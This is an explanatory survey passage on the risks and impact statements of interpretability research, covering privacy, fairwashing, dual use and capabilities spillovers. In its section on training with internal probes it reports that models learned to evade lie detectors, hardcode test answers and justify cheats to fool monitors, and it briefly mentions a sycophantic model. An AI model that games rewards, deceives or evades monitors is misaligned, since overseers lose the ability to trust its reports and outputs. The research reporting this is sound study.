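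The survey also covers ways the research could do harm, including misuse, failures in deployment and money diverted from better safety work. The risk closest to the evidence from doctors is false confidence. A developer may test a model less thoroughly after an internal audit finds nothing, just as a doctor may look less carefully at a lesion after reading a convincing explanation. To know whether the audit justified less testing, the developer would need an estimate of how often it misses real faults. So far, the blind audits have measured this only for planted faults.

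## Why do authors say this research has few immediate negative consequences, and are they right?

Many interpretability researchers write that their work has no negative consequences worth naming, or only distant ones. They are mostly right when they test a method on public models and public pictures. The claim is much weaker for explanations that display private training images, explanations that a developer picks to make a product look fair, audits that reveal the faults of a system in use, and methods that produce better image models. False confidence in an audit can also do harm, even when everyone involved is honest.

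### Where impact statements come from

An impact statement is the part of a research paper where authors say what good and harm their work may do. These statements became common in AI research in 2020, when NeurIPS, one of the field's largest conferences, required one in every paper. The next year, it replaced the free-form statement with a checklist.

Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos read a sample of the 2020 statements for *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021) and found that authors differed in how specific they were and how certain they sounded. Ashurst and colleagues collected all the statements for *AI Ethics Statements* (2021) and concluded that authors need better incentives and clearer guidance. Both studies describe what authors expected, so they can't show whether the authors were right.

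On the checklist, authors state whether their paper discusses both positive and negative effects on society. They can answer "yes", "no" or, if the work has no effect on society, "NA". Under the guidelines, which Arya, Rao and colleagues reproduce in *B-cosification* (2024), authors should point out any "direct path" to a negative application. For example, a paper that improves image generators should mention deepfakes, but a paper on a general method for training networks doesn't need to mention that it could help someone train a deepfake generator faster.

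Under this test, authors don't have to list every remote possibility. They can also leave out a harm that is large but indirect, so a statement that lists no harms may mean only that the authors saw no direct path to one.

The guidelines also ask authors to consider what could go wrong when the technology works correctly, when it gives wrong results, and when someone misuses it. Researchers who develop explanation methods could easily overlook the second case, where the wrong result is a false explanation. Every method that approximates a network will sometimes produce one.

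### What authors write

Some authors treat the question as irrelevant. Srivastava and colleagues answered "NA" for their concept bottleneck model because the work was technical. Taken literally, that answer means the model has no effect on society, good or bad. This is hard to reconcile with the hope that people will use it to understand and correct classifiers.

Others describe only benefits. *Interpretable Concept-Based Memory Reasoning* (2024) answers "yes" to the checklist question about positive and negative effects, but cites only a conclusion about interpretable and trustworthy AI. Arya and colleagues also answer "yes", list trust, validation and debugging as benefits, and elsewhere in the checklist call the effect of more explainable networks "overwhelmingly positive". *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026), a study of how 25 published image models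 separate objects from their backgrounds, reports no potential negative impacts.

A third group of papers gives a reason for expecting few immediate negative consequences, usually that the work releases nothing dangerous. *ScopeSAE* (2026) argues that its method uses existing models and that it releases only research code. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) notes that it created no new language model or collection of text, and considers its results unlikely to be misused.

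Some researchers who develop concept methods do name harms. Zhang and colleagues warn that ICE's explanations are approximate and can mislead people about why a model made a decision, and that showing training images as examples can disclose private information. Kowal and colleagues write that the Visual Concept Connectome, and explainable AI in general, may give users a false sense of security and lead them to deploy models that do more harm than good. They add that every new method makes conflicting explanations of the same model more likely, and that nobody knows how to resolve the conflicts.

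Wu, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-Guided Interpretability via Neural Chunking*, look for recurring patterns in the activity of groups of units and link them to concepts. The possible harms they list are easier manipulation of models, targeting of people, extraction of private information and false assurance. Their own experiments give some support to the first, because inserting a pattern into a network changed what it generated.

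However, *Discovering Chunks in Neural Embeddings for Interpretability* (2025), an earlier paper on the same approach, has a stock sentence instead, which acknowledges many potential consequences, "none which we feel must be specifically highlighted here". The approach can't have become much more dangerous within a few months, so differences between impact statements seem to depend partly on what the form requires and how much effort the authors put in. A reader shouldn't treat a short statement as evidence of low risk.

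A long list of harms can leave out how likely each one is. *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation* (2025) names five in one sentence: malicious manipulation, misplaced confidence, wider inequality of resources, exposure of private training data and distraction from governance. It doesn't say which are likely or whether the paper's method makes any of them worse. Arora and colleagues focus on the risk that someone could use their tool to make a model produce harmful outputs. They judge that greater transparency outweighs this risk, but they don't estimate the size of either.

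### The argument in four premises

The fullest defence of this kind of research comes from Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*. Their method traces which parts of a language model cause it to attend to particular words in a prompt. They say they foresee no direct negative impacts and explain why. Their reasoning applies equally well to image models, and it has four premises:

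1. The method studies models that already exist and doesn't give them new abilities.
2. It requires white-box access, so it doesn't enable new attacks on closed models.
3. People who want to misuse an open model already have simpler ways to do it.
4. Any remaining harm is indirect.

This is a much better argument than "the work is technical", because a reader can check each premise. Franco and colleagues also identify over-reliance on automatic descriptions as a more practical concern. That concern is well founded, because only 31% of the signals they tested for interpretability in Gemma-2 2B, the largest of the three models in that test, passed.

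The second premise holds only for closed models, because anyone can download an open model and inspect its activations. Much of the research on image models uses open ones, including all 25 models in the study of objects and backgrounds. For open models, the argument that the research has few immediate negative consequences depends mostly on the third premise.

The premises also mostly concern outsiders who attack someone else's model. They barely cover a developer who misuses explanations of its own model, or a patient whose photograph appears in an explanation.

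### Marginal risk

The third premise is a claim about marginal risk, meaning the harm that becomes possible or more likely because of a piece of work:

marginal risk = expected harm with the work − expected harm without it

Suppose 20 people a year misuse an open image model, and a new analysis tool would raise that number to 21. Even if all 21 people used the tool, it would add only one case of misuse a year, so blaming it for all 21 would overstate the risk. But an author who argues that people could misuse the model anyway still has to account for the extra case.

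Comparing the harm with and without the research can also undermine an author's claim that the research does little harm. If a hospital keeps its patients' photographs private and an explanation of a model shows five of them to strangers, the explanation adds nearly all the harm, because there would have been almost none without it. This is true even though there are simpler ways to attack the model.

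The comparison can also change over time. Simpler methods of misuse may dominate today because developers haven't managed to block them. Barez and colleagues describe language models whose training made them resistant to even 10,000 steps of harmful retraining. If developers can reliably block the simpler methods, a harder one that depends on knowledge of a model's internals could become the best one left. The third premise therefore needs rechecking as defences improve, and an author who relies on it should say which simpler methods they mean.

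### Private images and model details

Concept explanations often include example pictures, because a concept's score is hard to interpret without seeing what produces a high one. ICE chooses the training images that score highest for a concept and highlights the relevant regions. Zhang and colleagues showed participants in their study five images for each concept. If a hospital showed the same number for a skin classifier with two classes and 30 concepts per class, the explanation could contain up to 2 × 30 × 5 = 300 photographs of patients.

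Some of those photographs could identify people through a tattoo, a birthmark or a hospital tag. Choosing the highest-scoring images may increase this risk for rare concepts, because a small clinic might have only one or two patients with an unusual condition. This harm could occur when the method is working as intended, which is one of the cases authors should consider under the NeurIPS guidelines.

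The need for white-box access doesn't prevent this harm, because only the person who creates the explanation needs access to the model. When the hospital shares an explanation, it in effect gives readers some of its own access.

The same is true of details about the model. In ICE, a concept's weight in a class score is the same for every picture. If an explanation gives the amount of stripes in a crop as 1.5 and their contribution to the zebra score as 1.95, anyone can divide the two numbers and get a weight of 1.3. An explanation with many concepts would reveal much of the model's last step. A company might object because competitors could copy the model, but a regulator may well think the public benefit of knowing the weights is greater.

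Zhang and colleagues recommend using public images from people who have consented, or adding privacy protections. Either would remove most of the risk to patients. Generated pictures, like those LINE uses to test its labels, are another option, but they might omit details that matter in the real photographs. If the training images are already public, as in ImageNet, displaying a few of them reveals very little new information. The severity of this harm therefore depends far more on the pictures than on the method. Researchers who test only public pictures can honestly report a low risk while warning hospitals not to assume that their own risk is also low.

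### Explanations that make an unfair model look fair

A developer can also use explanations to hide a fault, which researchers sometimes call fairwashing. The developer has complete access to the model, so the second premise doesn't rule out this harm either.

The simplest way to hide a model's bias with TCAV requires no technical skill, because TCAV reports only on concepts that someone chooses to test. Suppose a company sells a system that rates job applicants from video and gives lower scores to people with dark skin. The company could test "smiling", "eye contact" and "office background" but not skin colour, and publish results that are accurate but don't mention it.

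A developer could also try several methods and publish the most flattering result. The disagreement that worries Kowal and colleagues makes this easier. Suppose there are 12 reasonable ways to explain a model, and each has a 20% chance of missing an unfair feature. If the misses are independent, the chance that at least one explanation looks clean is

1 − 0.8¹² ≈ 93%

The methods probably miss some of the same things in practice, so the chance would be lower. But the developer needs only one clean result, and the public has no way of knowing about the other 11.

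There is evidence for each part of this. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that their explanations changed depending on which labelled pictures they used, and Geirhos and colleagues showed that someone can tamper with a network's visualisations. But these were laboratory demonstrations, which don't show how often companies mislead people in this way.

Companies could mislead people before concept explanations existed, for instance by choosing favourable test data. The added risk is that these explanations make misleading claims more credible. A list of sensible-looking concepts seems to show how the system reasons, which a buyer may find more reassuring than an accuracy figure.

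An outside auditor can reduce this risk by choosing the concepts, the method and the test pictures, and by asking for every result. The auditor should also check the outputs directly, for example by changing the apparent skin colour in a set of videos and comparing the scores. That test would reveal that the system is unfair even if none of the 12 explanations did.

### Knowledge of a model's weak points

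Several impact statements acknowledge that detailed knowledge of a model's internals could help people attack it or weaken its safeguards. *MindCraft* (2025), which maps how a model separates concepts from layer to layer, mentions this as a theoretical possibility. *Dissecting the Black Box* (2026), which examines a language model that checks computer code for security flaws, acknowledges the more concrete risk that its findings could show people which kinds of flaws the model misses.

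The usual argument is much weaker here because people have a strong incentive to get past a security checker, and the finding concerns a particular weakness rather than a general method. A reader may not need access to the model to benefit from the finding. *Dissecting the Black Box* still concludes that the benefits outweigh the risks, because people who depend on a security checker need to understand its failures. It recommends that anyone deploying one test it against evasion and monitor it for attempts.

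Image models also differ in how much incentive people have to cheat them. Very few people want a melanoma classifier to give them the wrong answer, so publishing that it relies on rulers in the photos mainly helps doctors and developers. The same kind of finding about a system that detects forged documents or filters illegal images would interest the people the system is supposed to stop. Papers on these two kinds of model could use identical methods and deserve quite different impact statements.

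A published weakness is also more harmful if nobody can fix it quickly. Finding a fault can be much faster than repairing it, as Dreyer and colleagues learned with their melanoma classifier. If the fault is in an open model, many people may keep using old copies after the developer releases a better version.

### Better image models and surveillance

The NeurIPS guidelines mention surveillance as an example of misuse. This harm most directly tests the first premise, because some interpretability methods do produce new abilities or better models.

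Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2024), in *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP*, split an image model's final vector z into the contributions of its components:

z = c₁ + c₂ + … + c_N

They then score how important each component is for a visual feature such as colour, location or person. A program can use only the components that matter for location to search for pictures whose location resembles that of a reference photograph.

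Comparing only the location components can show that two photographs share a setting even when their complete vectors differ. Suppose two photographs taken on the same beach both have location components (1, 0), but their clothing components are (0, 2) and (0, −2). The complete vectors are (1, 2) and (1, −2), and their dot product is 1 − 4 = −3, which suggests the photographs are very different. The location components alone are identical, and their dot product is 1.

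This method gives the image model's user a new search function without retraining the model. An archivist could use it to sort old photographs by place, and someone else could use it to find out where a person has been. The first premise, as stated, is therefore false for this method. The added risk seems small, though, because people could already search pictures with text using CLIP, and "person" here is a broad visual feature like "animal" or "texture", far less specific than an individual face.

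Arya and colleagues go further by converting an ordinary image network into a new model whose class score is an exact weighted sum of the picture's pixel values, so a program can display the weights as a coloured image. Conversion matched the accuracy of an equivalent network trained from scratch, and did so 4.7 times faster for one design and 9 times faster for another. Some converted classifiers were also more accurate than the originals. This helps people who want interpretable models, but it doesn't fit the claim that such research only describes what exists.

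Even a purely descriptive study can help people build better models. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* presents its subject as important for more robust vision, such as a car's ability to detect an unfamiliar object in the road. It found that larger models generally made better use of shape, and that some kinds of training seemed to work better than others. A developer of surveillance cameras could use these findings as readily as a car maker could. Counting more robust vision as a benefit while reporting no possible harm from it is inconsistent, though the path to harm is indirect enough that the NeurIPS test wouldn't require the authors to mention it.

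Correcting a fault can also have mixed effects. Suppose cameras scan a million people, 100 of whom are on a watch list. The system recognises 90 of the 100 and wrongly matches 0.1% of everyone else, or about 1,000 people, so only 8% of its matches are correct. A concept audit then shows that the system relies on backgrounds. The developer fixes this, which reduces the false matches to about 100 and raises the share of correct matches to 47%.

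This would mostly be an improvement in a country with strong legal limits on surveillance, because 900 fewer people would be wrongly identified. In a country that uses the watch list against political opponents, the repair would make the system cheaper to run and more effective. Both countries could use the same audit method, and its inventors have little control over who uses it.

It isn't clear how often surveillance companies use concept analysis in this way. General progress in image recognition has probably helped them far more, and assessing papers one at a time tends to miss the harm from that progress. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) acknowledges that the biggest impact of better interpretability could be more capable AI.

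### Do defenders gain more than attackers?

A method that helps attackers can still be worth publishing if it helps defenders more. Technologies differ a lot in how much they favour defence. Better ventilation protects a building against many viruses without helping anyone make a worse one, whereas research that makes a virus spread more easily is much harder to use only for defence.

There are good reasons to think that interpretability research helps developers more than attackers. Developers normally have access to a model before anyone else, they have its training data, and one repair can protect every user. They can also use an analysis method repeatedly before release. Suppose a classifier has ten serious faults, and each run of an audit has an 80% chance of finding each one. After one run and repair, two faults remain on average. After three runs, the average is 10 × 0.2³ = 0.08. An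 outsider who then tries the same method will usually find nothing.

But this assumes that the misses are random and that every repair works. If the method always overlooks the same two faults, more runs won't help the developer or an outsider using the same method, so the danger from those faults would come from someone with a better method. And if repairs often fail, the developer may know about eight faults and still be unable to remove them.

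Defenders' advantage over attackers is probably largest for general methods, which a developer can apply to future models as well as the current one. It is smallest for a precise description of one weakness in one product, especially one its developer no longer maintains. Open models are in between, because attackers and defenders get access at the same time, but independent researchers can look for faults the developer missed.

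Reviews of the field are less optimistic than this argument. *Large Language Model Safety* (2024) and *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) both say that interpretability could make models more robust but also lead to stronger attacks. Barez and colleagues write that advances make both attackers and defenders more capable, and compare the research to red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail. None of the three measures which side gains more. The claim that defenders gain more is plausible, but it is based on reasoning about access and timing rather than a record of attacks prevented and enabled.

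### Disclosure and restriction

In their survey, Barez and colleagues give the most detailed recent account of the risks, and they contradict the premise that harm is distant. They classify false confidence and malicious use as current risks, tools that fail unnoticed in deployment as a near-term risk, and money diverted from other safety work as a long-term risk. These timings are judgements, which they support mostly with examples of what could happen rather than a count of actual incidents.

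To avoid false confidence, the survey recommends stating how much of a model an analysis covered. "No deception circuit exists" is a far stronger claim than "we found none among the 10% of connections that mattered most". A developer who reports the result without saying how much of the model was analyzed could easily make it sound like proof of safety.

To limit malicious use, the survey recommends responsible disclosure. Researchers who find a serious fault in a system in use should work with the developer to fix it before publishing the details. They should also weigh the possible harm of publishing a detailed analysis of safety-critical behaviour, and sometimes withhold the analysis. Developers should use several different safeguards and test them against people who know exactly how the safeguards work.

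Barez and colleagues do not think that dual use justifies restricting interpretability research itself. Openness lets others repeat the work, check it and find failures that would otherwise stay hidden, which matters a lot in a field where independent checks have overturned many explanations. If only developers could study their models, the public would have to trust companies that have a reason to present flattering results.

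Withholding a detail is a narrow restriction, but it still raises the question of who decides. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) asked whether some AI research, particularly on digital security, should undergo a risk assessment to determine how openly to share the results. It also recommended that people who withhold results explain why publicly, so that others can judge their reasons. Without a public explanation, a company could call an embarrassing fault a security risk and keep it secret indefinitely. In computer security, researchers often give a company a fixed period, such as 90 days, to fix a flaw, then publish the flaw even if it hasn't been fixed.

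A licence can limit misuse without requiring researchers to withhold their work. *CircuitKIT* (2026) offers interpretability tools free for research, education and audits, but its licence forbids uses that weaken the safety behaviour of deployed models. A company has something to lose if it breaks these terms. The licence would do very little to stop an anonymous person who intends to cause harm, so describing it as the mechanism that bounds the risk seems optimistic.

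### Which kinds of work the argument covers

The argument from four premises works well for much of the field, including most new methods for finding concepts and most tests of those methods' accuracy, but poorly when the research involves private data, a commercial product or a new model.

| Kind of work | Does the argument hold? | What the impact statement should cover |
|---|---|---|
| A new method, tested on public models and pictures | Mostly | How often the explanations are wrong |
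| A test of other people's methods | Yes, and it may reduce false confidence | Which models and pictures the result applies to |
| Explanations of a model trained on private pictures | No, because readers can see what only the developer could see before | Whose pictures appear, and whether they agreed |
| A developer's explanation of its own product | No, because the developer may be the one misusing it | Who chose the concepts, and what other results there were |
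| An audit of a system that people want to fool | Not until the developer has fixed the fault | What the researchers told the developer, and when |
| A method that produces a new or better model | Only if similar models are already available | What the new model can do that earlier ones can't |

The statement by Arya and colleagues shows how much a few specific sentences could add. They were asked about positive and negative effects, and wrote only that interpretability helps society trust and check models and helps developers debug them. They also said that their release needed no safeguards. A better statement could read:

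This paper describes a more efficient way to make image models interpretable, and releases code and model weights. The explanations could help developers find features that a model should not use. But they only show which parts of a picture contributed to a score, not whether those parts are a good reason for the answer, so people may accept a wrong answer because its explanation looks sensible. Someone could use the converted version of CLIP to sort pictures of people for surveillance, but the original CLIP is already public and performs about as well, so this release probably adds little to that risk. Some converted classifiers are more accurate than the originals, so anyone who converts a model that recognises people should assess it as a new model rather than rely on tests of the old one.

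It would be better still with a measurement, such as how often people accept the converted model's wrong answers with and without the explanation.

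## Does interpretability research speed up AI progress more than it aids safety?

An honest impact statement can still leave out a paper's largest effect, which may come from other researchers using it to build more powerful AI. Interpretability research has led to better models several times, including better image models. There is little evidence that it has sped up AI progress much overall, or that it has made AI safer.

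A capabilities externality is an unintended gain in the power of AI systems caused by safety research. A claim about "immediate" consequences does not cover such gains, because they come through other people's work, possibly years later.

More powerful AI may bring better medicine sooner, and it isn't harmful in itself. But developers don't yet know how to make very powerful systems reliably safe, and faster progress leaves them less time to learn how.

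### The debate about publishing

In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, Hobbhahn and Chan (2023) favour publishing research that tries to work out the computations inside a network, unless a finding advances capabilities more than safety. They argue that making AI safe probably requires many people who can build on one another's work, including newcomers outside private research circles. They add that researchers check their results more carefully when they know others will read them.

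Interpretability research could speed up AI progress in several ways. A change meant to make a network more readable might also make it more capable. A group of researchers who discussed this risk in 2023 knew of no such case, though some of the image classifiers that Arya and colleagues later converted to make them more readable were more accurate than the originals. An explanation of how a network works could also give someone an idea for a better design. Finally, a good tool could speed up ordinary development, because a developer who can see whether a network has learned a concept can adjust the training sooner.

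Hobbhahn and Chan expect interpretability's benefits for safety and for capabilities to grow together. If so, it may have done little for capabilities only because it isn't yet good enough to do much for anything. One person they consulted, identified only as Lucius, thinks that detecting deception properly would require understanding language models well enough to write one as good as GPT-2 by hand. Someone with that understanding could probably also design a far better model.

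Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, wants researchers to keep some findings private for this reason. He supports interpretability research and guesses that it isn't close to insights that would greatly improve AI. But he expects researchers to find ways to make AI much more capable before they can make it safe, and thinks they will need to have stopped publishing by then. He would like a network of people across organisations to share findings with one another and promise not to use them to build more powerful systems. He considers it much more important to keep direct capabilities research private.

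Others think the worry is overdone. Stephen Casper, in his reply to Hobbhahn and Chan, points out that many methods for making a network more readable also make it worse at its task. The skin-lesion model by De Santis and colleagues, for example, lost more than six points of accuracy. Neel Nanda would ask whether a result directly helps someone build more capable models, but considers the indirect effects too hard to predict and thinks worrying about them could paralyse the field.

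Many findings are also too specific to help anyone build a better model. One example is the finding that unit 403 of one melanoma classifier responds to scale bars. Hobbhahn and Chan see very little risk in describing one more circuit in a particular network, and fairly little in detection methods such as probes. They are most cautious about insights into how networks work in general. By that standard, most research on concepts in image models is low-risk.

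Even a gain in capabilities might be welcome if it also made models easier to understand. Hobbhahn and Chan imagine a discovery about superposition that makes language models both cheaper to run and easier to interpret. A world with those models might be safer than one where developers improve models by trial and error. But they doubt the benefit would last, because developers would soon modify the models in ways that made them harder to interpret.

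They also mention the smaller concern that future AI systems might read the research. This seems more plausible than it did in 2023, since AI agents now describe neurons and audit other models.

### The comparison in numbers

For Hobbhahn and Chan, the decision depends on how much a finding advances safety relative to capabilities. Some invented numbers help to show which part of the comparison matters most. Suppose a finding saves safety researchers 3 months of work if everyone can read it, and 2.5 months if only a trusted group can. Publishing has a 10% chance of speeding up AI progress by ten months and otherwise doesn't affect it. The trusted group keeps the secret, and a month of safety work saved is worth as much as a month of AI progress avoided. Then

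net gain from publishing = (3 − 2.5) − 0.10 × 10 = −0.5 months

The group should keep the finding to itself, even though publishing it would save three months of safety work and lose only one month on average, because the group can get most of the safety benefit without publishing.

If the chance of a large speed-up is 2% instead of 10%, publishing is better by 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 months. The two options are equal at 5%. If the group could save only one month without outside help, publishing would be better up to a 20% chance.

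The decision therefore depends on how much outsiders would add to the safety work compared with the chance of a large speed-up, not on the finding's total value for safety. A good track record is weak evidence about that chance. If each paper has a 10% chance of causing a large speed-up, five papers in a row will still be harmless 59% of the time. Hobbhahn and Chan warn against becoming confident after a few minor publications go well, because a small number of findings probably have most of the impact.

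### The H3 architecture

The standard example of a capabilities externality is H3, a language-model architecture from Fu, Dao and colleagues' *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (2022). Most language models use attention, which compares each token with the earlier ones. The computation grows with the square of the text's length, so going from 1,000 tokens to 10,000 takes about 100 times as much. H3 replaces attention with a state space model, which carries a running summary of the text forward. Its computation grows roughly as N log N for N tokens, so the same increase in length takes about 13 times as much.

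Fu and colleagues borrowed the idea from research on induction heads that Anthropic had published nine months earlier. An induction head is a part of a language model that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and makes the token that followed it more likely to come next. If a story has already mentioned "Mrs Dalloway", an induction head helps the model continue with "Dalloway" the next time "Mrs" appears.

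Fu and colleagues used small artificial tasks to find out why state space models were worse than attention at language. In one task, the model reads a string of symbols containing a special marker. When the marker appears again at the end, the model has to repeat the symbol that followed it the first time. A small attention model got 100% right, but an earlier state space model got only 35.6%. Fu and colleagues designed H3 to overcome this weakness, and it got 100%.

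*Interpretability Externalities Case Study* quotes two papers that acknowledge drawing on interpretability research. The H3 paper sketches how a two-layer attention model could solve a related recall task, and credits the induction-heads paper as the inspiration. The paper on Hyena, an architecture that builds on H3, says the work "would not have been possible" without research on the mechanisms of language models and other help.

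The borrowing probably mattered, though it's hard to say how much. State space models already existed, and someone could have noticed from their outputs that they were bad at repeating earlier words. But knowing about induction heads gave Fu and colleagues a specific skill to test for and a picture of how attention achieves it. The nine-month gap is also short enough to make even the word "immediate" a little doubtful.

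In his reply to the case study, Chan says researchers have credited interpretability with capability advances before, but he knows of none that lasted as models got larger. He doesn't think H3 should change anyone's mind much. As the case study had predicted, H3 did not replace attention in leading models.

H3's successors have done better. Gu and Dao's *Mamba* (2023) introduced an architecture that simplifies H3's basic block, and tested its main new idea on a version of the induction task. By 2025, Nvidia and IBM had released language models built mostly from Mamba-type layers, with a few attention layers. Nvidia reported that its Nemotron-H models ran up to three times as fast as ordinary models of similar size, with similar or better accuracy. Chan's claim that nothing lasted now looks too strong. But the gain is mainly in speed and cost, and much of it came from better algorithms and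 other work unrelated to induction heads.

People who commented on the case study also disagreed about whether a general finding helps capabilities or safety more. One argued that capabilities work will get most of the value because far more people do it and progress there is easier. Another replied that this doesn't follow, because one more way to improve a model may add little if many already exist, whereas the first workable solution to a hard safety problem could be enormously valuable. The answer therefore depends largely on whether interpretability can provide such a solution.

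The first commenter recommends research on specific safety questions, such as how a model represents values, over research that tries to explain everything. This could reduce how much the research speeds up AI progress, but it would also make researchers less likely to find dangers they hadn't thought to look for.

### Analysis that improved image models

Christopher Potts, the Stanford researcher who called Cammarata's argument a hunch, thinks that analysis often leads to better models. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), he replies to people who consider the field useless, so he presents these improvements as achievements, though Soares might consider them dangers. His examples include H3 and two cases from image models.

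In an older case, from 2013, Zeiler and Fergus developed a method for tracing a unit's activation back to the pixels responsible, and applied it to AlexNet, then the best-known image network. They found that its first layer was poor at capturing patterns of medium fineness and that its second layer contained artefacts from sampling the picture too coarsely. They therefore shrank the first layer's filters from 11 by 11 pixels to 7 by 7, and applied them at every second pixel instead of every fourth. The share of pictures whose right class wasn't among the network's top five answers fell by 1.7 percentage points.

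In the other, more recent case, *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) investigated strange bright spots in the attention maps of large image models. The spots tended to be in empty areas such as plain background. The models seemed to be using these patches of the image to store information about the whole picture, at the expense of information about the patches themselves. When Darcet and colleagues added a few spare tokens, called registers, to hold this information, the spots disappeared and the models got better at tasks that depend on where things are in a picture. DINOv3, the model whose concepts Fel and colleagues split into blocks, uses registers, so this improvement has lasted as models have grown.

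These are clearer examples than H3, because the researchers saw a fault inside a network and fixed it. But neither used named concepts, and there is no comparably well-known case of TCAV or a sparse autoencoder leading to a more powerful image model. Work on capabilities can also help interpretability. In Cammarata's experiments, changes that developers had introduced to help deep layers learn also made InceptionV1's last layer readable.

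Potts defines interpretability broadly enough to include informal study of how networks behave, such as the work that led to better ways of representing word order and so to language models that can handle very long texts. That example is a good answer to people who say that only larger models and more computation produce lasting gains. But under a definition this broad, almost any careful debugging counts as interpretability, and it would be surprising if none of it had improved models. A decision to keep sparse autoencoder results secret should therefore depend on the effects that sparse autoencoders in particular have had.

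Potts is much less positive about safety, where he had no success story to cite in August 2025. His main example is a version of GPT-4o that flattered users too much. OpenAI noticed the problem from the model's behaviour and fixed it by changing the training and instructions. As far as the public knows, interpretability played no important part. Anthropic's audits of Claude models and OpenAI's use of probes for routine monitoring have since improved the evidence. It is still easier to name a design that interpretability improved than a disaster it prevented, partly because a prevented disaster leaves little evidence.

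### Training on internal signals

A developer can also use interpretability to change a model directly, by including a signal from its internals in training. Suppose the developer of a melanoma classifier penalises the network whenever its ruler unit activates. The network might stop relying on rulers, or it might encode the same information in other units. In the second case, the fault would remain but the developer would no longer have a way to detect it, because an auditor who checked the ruler unit would find nothing.

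Hobbhahn and Chan warn that if developers train against every known test for deception, their models may pass all of them and still deceive people in ways nobody has thought of. They call this leaking the test set, and recommend keeping some tests in reserve. Nanda replies that this kind of training could easily improve both safety and capabilities. He thinks it is important to try it and find out whether it works or just makes the failures more subtle.

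For a language model, the developer might subtract a probe's score from the reward:

reward = task score − λ × probe score

Here λ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose λ is 1, cheating on a task scores 1.0 and an honest attempt scores 0.4. If the probe scores cheating at 0.9 and honesty at 0, the rewards are 0.1 for cheating and 0.4 for honesty, so training favours honesty. But if the model finds a way of cheating that the probe scores at only 0.1, the reward is 0.9, and training will favour that instead.

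Training a language model with a lie detector can make it honest or teach it to evade the detector. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025), Cundy and Gleave used a detector to help label a model's answers during training. When the training method let models explore many answers of their own, some learned to evade the detector and were deceptive more than 85% of the time. The same method produced honest models if the detector caught a high enough share of lies, or if the training strongly penalised departures from the original model's behaviour. Training on a fixed set of answers kept deception below 25% with realistic detectors, probably because models had less chance to discover what the detector missed.

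*The Obfuscation Atlas* (Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2026) tested a more natural situation, in which a model could pass coding tests by writing the expected answers into its program. Some models' activations changed until the probe no longer recognised deception. This happened even when the training didn't penalise the model for triggering the probe, so a detector can stop working just because training continues. Other models learned to add a justification for the cheat, which kept the probe from detecting it. Training could still produce honest models if it strongly penalised both triggering the probe and departing from the original model.

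Another approach is to remove a concept during training. In *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*, Casademunt, Juang and colleagues (2025) studied language models that start giving harmful answers to unrelated questions after training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code. They found directions in the activations linked to the unwanted concepts and removed those directions throughout training. The models gave about a tenth as many harmful answers and still learned the narrow task. This may work better than a penalty because the model can do well on the task without getting around the intervention.

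Goodfire's *Features as Rewards* (2026) trained a model to be more accurate by using probes of internal activations to detect false statements and set the reward. The resulting model was 58% less likely to make things up when it ran alongside the probes. The probes read a frozen copy of the original model, so training could not alter the activations they relied on, but the model could still learn to write false statements that the probes missed.

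A model that makes fewer things up is both safer and a better product, so work toward that goal is partly meant to improve capabilities. The results so far justify more experiments, but a developer who trains a model with a probe shouldn't use the same probe as evidence that the finished model is safe. An auditor needs a tool that played no part in the training, and has to check that it still works on the finished model.

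### OpenAI's talks with Goodfire

Developers are willing to pay a lot for interpretability. In November 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI had explored buying Goodfire, which Anthropic already backed, for more than $5 billion. According to Mowshowitz, Goodfire reportedly turned OpenAI down because it thought it could be more valuable in other ways.

The price is some evidence that interpretability is strong enough to affect AI progress, but it doesn't show why OpenAI wanted the company. The talks took place while OpenAI was trying to understand its security breaches, which suggests a safety purpose. OpenAI may also have wanted to hire Goodfire's staff or keep them from a competitor. Goodfire's current work at OpenAI includes debugging training runs, which could make models safer but also speed up development in the way Hobbhahn and Chan described.

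Commercial demand could also affect which questions researchers choose. Nanda told Hobbhahn and Chan that he would be sad to see a field in which people gained status for improving models instead of understanding them. A company that sells interpretability to AI developers has reason to do both the improving and the understanding.

### Ways to release a finding

Open publication lets the most people check a finding, correct it or build on it. Its main drawback is that nobody can take it back. Hobbhahn and Chan point out that most people who work on machine learning aren't focused on safety, so a wider audience usually includes a larger share of readers who want to improve capabilities. A post on a specialist safety forum reaches a more safety-minded audience than a conference paper, unless it goes viral. Open publication seems clearly right for a new way to name units in a public image classifier.

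Delaying publication gives safety researchers a useful head start only if some of them already have the finding and can use it in the meantime. Everyone else has to wait, and some will waste months rediscovering the result. If Anthropic had held back its work on induction heads for six months, H3 might have appeared six months later, or Fu and colleagues might have found the same weakness on their own.

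Researchers who share a finding only within a trusted group keep more control over it, but fewer people can spot mistakes. The group would exclude newcomers and most academics, and someone would have to decide whom to trust. Many leading interpretability researchers work for companies that are building more powerful models, so a promise not to use a finding to improve capabilities could conflict with their employer's interests. Lucius suggests confidentiality agreements and notes that organisations have little infrastructure for sharing research securely.

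Barez and colleagues recommend telling the developer first about serious faults in systems people are using. OpenAI asked for this in September 2026, in principles for outside assessors that include time to fix findings before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). The protocols it announced in November provide for responsible disclosure periods.

The drawback is that the developer gains some control over what the public learns. Under Apollo's agreement, which Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI can request the removal of confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions. It can't do so just because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Readers would then know that evidence was missing but couldn't check it.

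Telling the developer first could be the worst choice for a general insight into how networks learn. The developer has the staff and computing power to turn the insight into a stronger model, and outside safety researchers would be the last to hear of it.
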